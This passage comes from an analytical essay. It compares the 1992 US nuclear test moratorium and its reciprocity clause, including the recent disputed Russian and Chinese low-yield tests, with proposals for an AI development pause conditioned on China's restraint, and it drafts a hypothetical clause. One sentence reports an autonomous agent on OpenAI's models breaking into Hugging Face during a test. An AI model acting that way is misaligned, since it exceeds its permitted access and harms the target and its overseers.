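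Of the four explanations, confidence in the weapons is the strongest, because it applies equally to presidents who supported the treaty and to those who rejected it. Clinton, in his sixth safeguard, and Rice, in a statement twelve years later, gave the same reason for a future test, namely a serious fault in a warhead the country depended on. The advantage in past tests strengthened the case for waiting, but on its own it would hardly have restrained a president whose main warhead had failed. Section 507 had made the right to test depend on what foreign governments did, but in practice presidents considered the condition of American warheads, which they could not learn from a foreign explosion.

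## What counts as another state's test, 2019–2026

No government has announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea did in September 2017. Since 2019, American officials have accused first Russia and then China of secretly setting off explosions too small for foreign instruments to identify with confidence. Congress never defined "a nuclear test" in the 1992 law, so it is uncertain whether such an explosion counts as one.

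India's tests ended the American ban in 1998, so these accusations do not change what a president may legally do. They would have mattered more if the text the Senate passed in August 1992 had become law, because it allowed only a Russian test to end the ban. A president who wanted to test in 2019 would then have had to claim that Russia had already tested.

### The accusation against Russia

On 29 May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia "probably is not adhering" to its moratorium in a manner consistent with zero yield. He was referring to hydronuclear experiments at Novaya Zemlya. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials did not substantiate the charge or say when the alleged experiments took place. When a reporter asked whether Russia was actually exceeding zero yield, Ashley answered only that it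 had "the capability to do it". Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called the accusation "a crude provocation".

The State Department's annual reports on arms control compliance have been firmer. Stanford University's Hoover Institution quotes their finding that some Russian activities "have demonstrated a failure to adhere to the zero-yield standard". The April 2025 report repeated the earlier assessments by reference and identified no new problems.

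The two governments may partly disagree about what counts as a test. Russia and China each declared a moratorium without saying what it covered. The Congressional Research Service cites a National Academies report which found that both might think the test-ban treaty permits hydronuclear experiments. But in 2017 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, co-wrote an essay stating that the treaty prohibits nuclear explosions "whatever the yield", which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

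American officials have not always counted these experiments as tests either. Los Alamos secretly conducted them during the moratorium of 1958–1961, and in 1995 several senators insisted that they were not tests. The United States adopted the zero-yield standard only in August 1995, almost three years after Congress wrote the reciprocity clause. A lawyer could therefore argue that Congress in 1992 did not mean to count a nuclear release equal to a few pounds of explosive as a test. A president eager to test would have cited the stricter standard his government now applies, and section 507 did not require him to get anyone's agreement on this point before acting.

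### Talk of an American test, and Russia's withdrawal

The first Trump administration discussed an American test a year after Ashley's speech. The Washington Post reported that officials from several agencies had met on 15 May 2020 and considered a demonstration explosion, and that one senior official had suggested a "rapid test" to pressure Russia and China.

Russia ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, while remaining a signatory. Russian officials said they wanted to "mirror" the American position, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) likewise describes the aim as putting the two countries on an equal legal footing. President Vladimir Putin said Russia would continue to refrain from testing only if the United States did.

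This was Russia's own reciprocity condition, and someone could have tried to invoke it almost immediately. On 18 October 2023, the day the Russian parliament completed the withdrawal, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, detonated 16 metric tons of chemical explosive in a Nevada tunnel. Kimball (2024) explains in *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* that the explosion was meant to improve the detection of foreign tests. The NNSA had notified the treaty's monitoring organisation in advance, but two days after the explosion the deputy speaker of Russia's upper house demanded an international assessment of whether it had broken the treaty.

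Ryabkov replied that a chemical explosion would violate neither the treaty nor the American moratorium, and the matter ended there. Seismometers outside the site could not have shown whether the explosion was chemical or nuclear, because they cannot reliably distinguish the two at very low yields. The Russian government had to rely partly on American assurances, and it accepted them because it did not want to resume testing that autumn.

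### Trump's instruction of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, on his way to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump wrote on his social network that "because of other countries' testing programs" he had ordered the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". He added, "That process will begin immediately."

Trump gave the order to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, which tests missiles. The Department of Energy tests warheads. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order had therefore gone to the wrong department if Trump meant nuclear explosions, and that some people thought he meant missile flights. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify which he meant.

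In a *60 Minutes* interview recorded the next day, Trump said, "Russia's testing, and China's testing, but they don't talk about it," and promised that the United States would test too. He also named North Korea and Pakistan, whose last known nuclear tests were in 2017 and 1998. His remarks are more naturally read as referring to nuclear explosions, although he did not say so outright.

His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then gave a much milder account. According to Defense Daily's *Trump*, Wright said the government was planning "systems tests", which check the other parts of a weapon, and that "these are not nuclear explosions". If he was right, the order changed very little, since the laboratories already run such tests and had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024.

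Officials later returned to talking about explosive tests. An American official in Vienna said the United States would "begin testing activities on an equal basis with other nuclear-armed states". In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. The Hoover Institution concludes that the administration intended to match those tests, but that nobody had said how large the American ones would be.

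US diplomacy also changed on 31 October 2025, when the United States voted against an annual UN resolution supporting the test-ban treaty and the global moratorium. The resolution passed by 174 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. The American delegate said his government was not currently pursuing ratification and could not support calls for it.

By late November 2026 the United States had not conducted a nuclear explosion. The most visible recent event at the Nevada site was another chemical explosion, on 30 September 2026, which the NNSA (2026) described as a way to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. Workers detonated conventional explosives in a large cavity they had dug about 300 metres underground, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The newspaper added that Washington still had not clearly said whether explosive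 nuclear tests would resume.

### The accusation against China

The cavity imitated a technique that American officials say China has used. On 6 February 2026, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018".

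DiNanno also said that China's activities included "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". His wording left it unclear whether any test of that size had taken place. He accused China of hiding its explosions by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that the blast pushes less hard on the surrounding rock and sends out weaker seismic waves.

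On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, published some of the evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich time on the day in question. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, and that it did not look like an earthquake or mining.

Robert Floyd heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which runs the treaty's monitoring network. On 6 February he said that the network "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test, in a statement reproduced in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). After Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd said in a second CTBTO statement (2026) that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave for them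 are roughly 60 kilometres apart.

The statements are compatible because the first covered what the network could identify as a nuclear test, while the second covered everything it had recorded. Floyd said the network can currently identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The two events were far smaller, and from this data alone "it is not possible to assess the cause".

China denied the charge. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) reports that Ambassador Li Song cited Floyd's first statement on 11 February as proof that the accusation was "completely groundless". The statement could not prove that, because the network identifies nothing below 500 tonnes and so cannot rule out a 10-tonne test. Li also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

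Outside experts could not settle the question either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the region at the time of the alleged test. Its compressional (push-pull) waves were strong compared with its shear (side-to-side) waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar when the data come mostly from one good station, and that it could not locate the source precisely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined satellite images and reached no conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reported in February that no other government had confirmed the charge, and in October the Arms Control Association still knew of no independent confirmation.

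The published evidence therefore shows that something shook the ground near the Chinese test site, but not that the cause was nuclear. Yeaw may have had secret intelligence that pointed more clearly to a test. American officials waited more than five and a half years to make the accusation publicly.

### How large was it?

Even if the event was a nuclear explosion, estimates of its size vary widely. Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the yield was about 10 tons if China had used normal test methods, and higher if it had muffled the blast. The Hoover Institution, using a 2012 National Academies report, gets about 20 tons from the same magnitude.

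Decoupling would raise these figures. The strongest muffling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield of a test by a factor of 70. Liang writes that in hard rock, like that at the Chinese site, the factor would be about 20 to 40. If China muffled the explosion that well, the true yield was between 200 tons (10 × 20) and 800 tons (20 × 40).

| Nuclear yield | What the figure refers to |
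|---|---|
| Up to about 2 kilograms | A hydronuclear experiment of the kind the United States might hold |
| 10 to 20 tons | The event of June 2020, if it was a nuclear test without muffling |
| 200 to 800 tons | The same event, if a cavity in rock muffled it by a factor of 20 to 40 |
| About 500 tonnes | The smallest test the CTBTO says its network can identify |

Monitors can detect explosions smaller than 500 tonnes at sites they know well. Researchers at the Livermore laboratory reported in 2020 that the network might detect a test of only a few tons by comparing a new signal with records of past explosions at the same site. However, identifying a signal's cause is harder than detecting it, and inspectors cannot yet visit a suspected site to look for radioactive traces.

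China has a plausible reason to run such risks. It conducted only 45 tests before its moratorium, about half of them in the atmosphere, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The 2012 National Academies report found that tests below 100 tons could help a state check safety and develop small fission weapons, and that tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help it improve designs for the implosion that starts a warhead. But to field types of strategic weapon outside its experience, China would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton each, which monitors would likely detect even if China tried to hide them.

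### Parity and the reciprocity clause

Trump's demand for tests "on an equal basis" sounds like the reciprocity clause, since both tie American testing to what other states do. But the clause only permits American tests, and every president since 1998 has left that permission unused. Trump cited a foreign programme as a reason to order American tests.

The clause also treats all tests alike. A 10-kiloton Indian explosion freed the United States to test underground at any size its treaties allow, just as a one-megaton Russian explosion would have. Under a policy of parity, however, the size of the foreign test determines the size of the American one, so the government has to know how large the foreign test was as well as whether it happened.

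The table gives possible yields for the June 2020 event ranging from 10 to 800 tons. If the administration matched 10 tons and China had actually exploded 800, the American test would fall far short of parity. If it matched 800 tons and the event was an earthquake, the United States would be the first major nuclear power to break the moratorium openly. The administration could instead match the hydronuclear experiments it attributes to Russia, whose yield of up to two kilograms is about the same as the four pounds that American negotiators gave up in 1995.

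Parity has an advantage over the clause in that a government matching its rival can stop when the rival stops, whereas the clause lifted the American ban permanently after another state's test. But matching works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Putin said in October 2025 that "if tests are conducted by others, we will respond in kind". If Washington tested in response to a secret Russian experiment that Moscow denies, Moscow would treat the American test as the first one and respond to it.

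The two sides would also disagree about what equality means. The United States has conducted more than 20 times as many tests as China. An equal number of new tests would leave that gap in place, and Chinese officials could argue that China was entitled to close it.

### The clause moves to title 10

On 18 December 2025, seven weeks after Trump's instruction, Public Law 119-60, the annual defence authorisation act, moved the clause from section 2530 of title 50 of the U.S. Code to section 6121 of title 10, which covers the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service had cited the old number two days earlier.

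The sentence on underground tests was moved unchanged, along with the ban on spending to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere. Congress did not define a nuclear test, raise the standard of proof or choose a later date.

The new section, like the one it replaced, therefore describes a ban that has already ended. Someone could argue, as with the 2013 restatement, that Congress must have meant to create a new ban. In 2013, North Korea's next test soon made that argument irrelevant, but no state has openly tested since December 2025, so the argument would matter now if a court accepted it. A court would probably reject it, because the text still counts every foreign test since 1996 and moving a provision to another title does not normally change its meaning.

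Congress could restore the ban by replacing the 1996 date with a current one. But if it kept the rest of the sentence, a president might soon end the ban by asserting that China had conducted another small test. The law would not require him to publish his evidence or show that the explosion exceeded any particular size.

### What still restrains a president

The 1963 and 1974 treaties still limit the United States to underground tests of at most 150 kilotons. A president could end the duty that comes with signing the comprehensive test-ban treaty by making clear that the country does not intend to join it. The October 2025 statement to the UN did not go that far, because it said only that the United States was not "currently" seeking ratification.

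Money is a stronger check in principle. The Arms Control Association estimates that a full underground test with instruments would cost several hundred million dollars. The NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal year 2010, and instead pays for the relevant staff and equipment from broader programmes. For one of these, which covers research, technology and engineering, the agency requested $4.2 billion in fiscal year 2026, an increase of $1.1 billion. Such broad accounts probably let a president begin preparations without asking Congress for money specifically for a nuclear test, unless Congress prohibits that use.

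Environmental and safety laws would slow the president down. A 2012 National Academies study found that complying with them takes up more of the preparation time than the technical work does. However, the NNSA asserts in its planning document that a president can declare a national emergency and waive "applicable statutory and regulatory restrictions". A waiver upheld in court would remove the main cause of delay but would not provide money that Congress had refused.

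The official estimate is that a nuclear test would take 24 to 36 months from a president's decision. The Arms Control Association thinks a simple demonstration might take 18 months. When Kimball visited the Nevada site in November 2023, he saw weather-worn equipment and spools of cable in an outdoor yard, and the large cranes that once lowered instruments into the shafts were gone. Smaller hydronuclear tests could use the existing underground laboratory, but only after costly modifications.

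If serious preparations had begun on the day of Trump's post, an 18-month schedule would run until April 2027 and a 36-month one until October 2028, three months before his term ends. The lack of a test by the end of 2026 therefore does not show that he has given up the idea. Kimball's companions on the visit expected foreign governments and analysts using commercial satellite images to easily notice preparations for a large test.

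Several members of Congress tried to stop him by law. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to prevent new tests on the day of the post, and Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, announced a similar effort in the House the next day. On 5 November Catherine Cortez Masto and Jacky Rosen, the two Democratic senators from Nevada, introduced another bill with colleagues from western states. The Nevada legislature had unanimously backed the moratorium that May. A separate bill would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, so opponents of testing would have a better chance if they attached a restriction to a spending bill the president wanted, as Hatfield and Exon did in 1992. The clause that Congress re-enacted in December 2025 contained no new restriction.

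### The case for resuming tests

The administration appeals to equality, arguing that Russia and China gain knowledge without consequence if they secretly conduct explosions that the United States has forgone. In April 2026, Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, repeated to a House committee the State Department's finding that China had tested and tried to hide it. At his confirmation hearing a year earlier, he had said he "would not advise" testing because the United States already had more test data than any other country.

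A second argument concerns the effects of nuclear explosions on modern equipment. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, told a New York conference in November 2026 that existing models of these effects describe transistors thousands of times larger than those in a current phone. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) reports his scenario, in which China explodes a nuclear weapon in space and the electromagnetic pulse disables American-made arms in South Korea as North Korea invades.

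Luckey sells military electronics and admitted that he could not be confident his own products would survive, so his concern is worth considering. Smith, Reid and Thurmond raised a similar concern in 1992. But a pulse over such a wide area comes from radiation striking the upper atmosphere, where the 1963 treaty forbids the United States to test. An underground explosion could expose modern chips to radiation, but that would answer only part of his question.

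Some former officials want to shorten the preparation time without necessarily testing. One argued that the NNSA should "move to immediate test readiness" to give the president more options. Faster preparation would make an American threat to respond more credible, but foreign governments might see drilling and cranes in Nevada as proof that a test was coming and begin their own preparations.

### The case against

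According to the Hoover Institution, no American official has claimed that the current warheads need explosive tests. The 2012 National Academies report found that hydronuclear tests would have limited value for the United States, given its other tools, and some benefit for Russia. Matching the small Russian experiments would therefore give the United States little besides a political signal.

Losey's *Experts* (2025) reports that specialists agree other countries would follow a full American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian ambassador in Vienna, said that Moscow would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures if any country tested, and that it was too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief,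 had warned in August of "reciprocal tests and an arms race", according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, added that explosions would endanger Nevadans' health and the state's economy. Opponents can also cite a 2024 University of Maryland survey in which 75 per cent of Americans supported the global moratorium.

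The opponents are more convincing about what a rival could learn, because the tests it can hide are also the ones from which it would learn least about new strategic weapons. They are less convincing on fairness. If China did set off an explosion with a yield of hundreds of tons in a cavity and nobody could prove it, a moratorium without inspections restrains the governments that keep it more than those that cheat. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball replied that "two nuclear wrongs don't make a right", but conceded that the monitoring network cannot resolve very small events.

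His remedy is for the nuclear powers to observe one another's subcritical experiments. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of the NNSA, offered to let other governments bring radiation detectors to American experiments if they allowed the same at theirs. The output of neutrons and gamma rays in these experiments falls off very quickly because no chain reaction sustains it, so a detector could confirm zero yield without revealing the device's design. Two of the experts who visited Nevada with Kimball thought inspectors could also measure the radioactive remains of a contained experiment months or years later. Talks on the offer had not started when Kimball wrote in early 2024, and in October 2026 he was still urging the nuclear powers to begin them.

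## Writing an AI pause that depends on a rival's restraint

Kimball wants the nuclear powers to watch one another's experiments, and people who want to slow artificial intelligence have a similar problem, because nobody wants to stop without proof that a rival has stopped too. The most capable AI systems, called frontier models, come mainly from a few companies in the United States and China. Companies train these models by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that American industry leaders increasingly thought progress might have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

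In 1992 Congress stopped American nuclear tests without waiting for a treaty, but provided that the ban would no longer apply after 1996 if other countries tested. A law pausing AI development could try to do the same.

### Nuclear precedents in AI proposals

Arms control is a common model for limits on AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lists no test ban among its models. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to prohibit AI smarter than people, also uses arms control agreements as analogies. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has mentioned the Strategic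 Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War, as Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper.

These precedents are all negotiations or agreements between governments. Section 507 is a different model because it is a statute, which one country can pass before any agreement exists.

### What the proposals ask of rivals

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for coordination, not to slow down now. The request therefore required nothing of China except its eventual participation.

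Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The third depends on China, and Amodei wanted it only "to the extent this is possible", because compliance is hard to verify. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supported continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

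Anthropic had once committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member wrote that the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Tying oneself to the mast is almost exactly what political scientists mean by tying hands. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and when the company lacks a significant lead over them, it no longer promises to pause.

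Section 507's reciprocity clause depended on what another country did, whereas a condition about a lead depends on how good the rival's models are. A competitor can therefore end the duty to pause by catching up, without breaking any promise. A government could hardly offer such terms to the country that is behind, because they would reward it for staying behind.

By June 2026 Anthropic was describing a pause that looked more like a reciprocal moratorium. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, frontier laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's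 Senate office.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the text of a possible treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, but people could keep using existing AI. The agreement would include the rival's restraint from the first day.

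The proposal closest to section 507 comes from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. American companies would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The 1992 law also began with an unconditional halt and made only the later ban conditional.

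Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a pause on training, modifying or fine-tuning any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. A new federal department would adjust that threshold every year. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, so its end would depend on the US government's actions, not another country's. The bill would also direct the government to pursue international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

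An earlier Sanders bill, introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction of large data centres until Congress passed AI safety laws. According to Congress.wiki's summary, it would also restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This reverses the reciprocity in section 507, because a rival that refused to legislate would face export restrictions while the American moratorium stayed in force.

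### The opponents

President Trump rejects the idea. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that he refused any "globalist scheme to control AI". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models but includes measures against national security risks.

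The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times also criticized Amodei's essay, calling it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a company that makes AI video tools, objected that Amodei's milder plan relied on a trustworthy regulator without explaining how to keep one trustworthy. He also thought that the largest laboratories would get to write the rules meant for them, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported.

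Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need many Republican votes to override a veto. Section 507 became law as part of a spending bill, and supporters of an AI pause would probably need to attach it to a similar bill.

### A hypothetical clause

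The text below is invented. It borrows the structure of section 507 and the threshold of the House bill.

> (a) After 30 June 2027, no one subject to United States law may train an AI system with 10²⁵ operations or more, or use an AI system to do research on a more capable one.
>
> (b) Subsection (a) does not bar work to test, secure or control an AI system if the work stays within a yearly limit on computing and independent evaluators inside the company confirm its purpose.
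>
> (c) The President shall send Congress a plan for an agreement with China on equal limits and inspection, and may not issue a certificate under subsection (d) before doing so.
>
> (d) If the President certifies that a developer under Chinese control has, after 30 June 2027, done what subsection (a) forbids, and that China has failed to stop it, the certificate suspends the prohibition for 180 days. A panel of scientists with access to the evidence shall publish its opinion within 30 days.
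>
> (e) The President may renew the suspension only by certifying a further breach.

### What would it pause, and from when?

Congress did not define "nuclear test" in the 1992 law, but everyone could recognise an ordinary one. AI development has no single event like an explosion, and the effect of a pause depends heavily on which part of the work stops.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group estimated that such a delay, with other research continuing, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it may not use that model in research on future ones. The group calculated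 that keeping this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that wait delays automated research by about two months and automated office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown, but the comparison is plausible. Researchers who cannot start a big training run can still improve their methods, and will use them when the run begins.

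A ban on large training runs alone would therefore achieve little, so subsection (a) also covers research by AI systems. This second prohibition is much harder to define. As Amodei points out, companies have for years used AI for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters data, and at the other extreme a model might one day build its successor with no human involved. Read literally, subsection (a) forbids both. A narrower text would have to specify how much AI help is allowed, a question that resembles the 1995 argument over whether four pounds of nuclear yield made an experiment a test.

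Definitions can also exclude the event that prompted them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu of California and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

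Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder measure, agreeing with China to cap the electrical capacity of new data centres. Inspectors could count power stations and buildings more easily than calculations. But the cap would not restrict what existing data centres are used for, and it would hinder ordinary uses of AI along with dangerous ones.

The start date raises a different problem. Section 507 gave other states four years to finish their own tests, which did the United States little harm. Four years' notice of an AI pause would give every developer a reason to train as much as possible before the deadline. The hypothetical clause allows about six months, which is still long enough for developers to rush.

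A nine-month halt would also be riskier for AI now than it was for nuclear testing in 1992. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. An unconditional nine-month pause could erase that entire lead if China carried on. Lifland accepts the risk because he thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, far longer than any American lead would last, and that only a deal with China can provide it.

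### Safety work and the negotiating plan

The 15 tests allowed by the 1992 law were meant to make warheads safer, but the laboratories' 1993 list included tests to develop designs and study basic physics. If an AI pause exempted safety research, a company would be similarly tempted to include other work. Research into why a model deceives people can also show how to make a model better at planning, and the company itself would describe the purpose of the research.

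Still, a pause that banned such research would defeat its own aim. Amodei dismisses the 2023 calls for a halt because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research, and studying them takes a lot of computing. Subsection (b) therefore permits the research but caps the total amount, as Congress capped the number of tests, and calls for someone outside the company to confirm its purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes private auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information, so that developers would not be "grading their own homework". Auditors could check that a project matched its description, but they would have more trouble predicting whether its results would also make models more capable.

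The negotiating plan in subsection (c) corrects a weakness in the 1992 law. Bush left the required plan for a test ban out of his 1993 report, and the law's only penalty was to bar tests without a proper report. The hypothetical clause likewise allows no suspension of the pause until the president sends a plan.

A president who disliked the pause could satisfy this requirement with a few pages of little substance. It is more useful under a president who is willing to talk, and some talks already exist to build on. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the two governments' AI dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits before either side agrees to any.

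### Whose breach counts?

Any foreign state could end the 1992 ban by testing a nuclear weapon, which made an early end more likely. An equally broad AI clause would be weaker still, because a private company in any country with enough chips could end the pause. The hypothetical clause names China because only Chinese laboratories are close behind the American ones.

Naming a country in the clause is not enough, because its companies can operate elsewhere. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia, has faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. A Chinese developer could also rent computers abroad, so subsection (d) refers to who controls the developer, not where the machines are. The clause still misses some ways of gaining on a rival. A laboratory that stole an American model would not break the clause, because it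 would have trained nothing, but it might gain more from the theft than from a year of its own work.

Only governments conduct nuclear tests, so the 1992 law did not have to account for a company testing without permission. A Chinese firm, however, might train a large model without Beijing's knowledge, so the AI clause depends on whether China failed to stop the training. That gives the Chinese government a reason to police its industry. The American president must also judge whether China failed, and the clause does not specify how long he must wait.

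If one American company broke the law, Beijing might treat this as an American breach and resume training, and the president could then certify China's training as the first violation by a state. The clauses in both countries' laws would need the same rule for violations by private companies, or a single dishonest company could end both pauses.

### Could anyone see a breach?

India announced its 1998 nuclear explosion and seismometers abroad recorded it, so nobody had to certify that it had happened. An AI training run produces no comparable signal that other countries can detect. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does every other use of the same chips, such as answering customers' questions. Scher concedes that distinguishing harmless AI work from dangerous work is one of the hardest parts of verifying a treaty.

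The size of a training run still matters, much as a test's yield matters to seismologists. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. These are round figures for a leading chip of 2023. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to complete a run.

| Number of chips | Power | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
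|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | 289 days |

A developer with 1,000 chips could reach the House bill's threshold of 10²⁵ in under a year, in a building that used no more power than an ordinary factory. A run a hundred times larger would take 100,000 chips most of a year. A site of that size needs heavy power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and its developer has to buy the chips from a supplier. The bill's threshold is therefore far too low for foreign intelligence to police, even if it works as a domestic rule.

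Even at a large site, an outside observer can tell only that computing is taking place. A Chinese company could switch 100,000 chips from serving customers to training a new model, and a satellite photograph would look the same the next day. Such training is harder to detect than a muffled nuclear test, which at least leaves an unusual seismic record to argue about.

amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* compares new technical tools for checking AI work with the ones that made nuclear agreements possible. Ideally, such a tool would show that a chip had not been used to train a forbidden model, while keeping its actual use secret, just as a radiation detector could confirm zero yield without exposing a warhead's design.

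AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for that technology. The United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies to inspect records and question staff. This would make cheating at a known company difficult, because many engineers would have to lie. Audits would help less against a secret military project with its own staff and chips. They would also require each country to let outsiders into companies whose methods the other country would like to copy.

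Before any agreement, the president would have no auditors in China. He would rely on intelligence, chip sales, and the models that Chinese companies chose to release. A surprisingly good model might come from a forbidden training run, or from better methods and a legal run. Officials and outside experts have long disagreed over a single faint signal from the disputed low-yield test of June 2020, and a forbidden training run might leave no signal at all. The hypothetical clause therefore requires both a certificate and a published opinion. The panel could not overrule the president, but he would find it awkward to suspend a pause using evidence that its members had called worthless.

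### How fast could each side restart?

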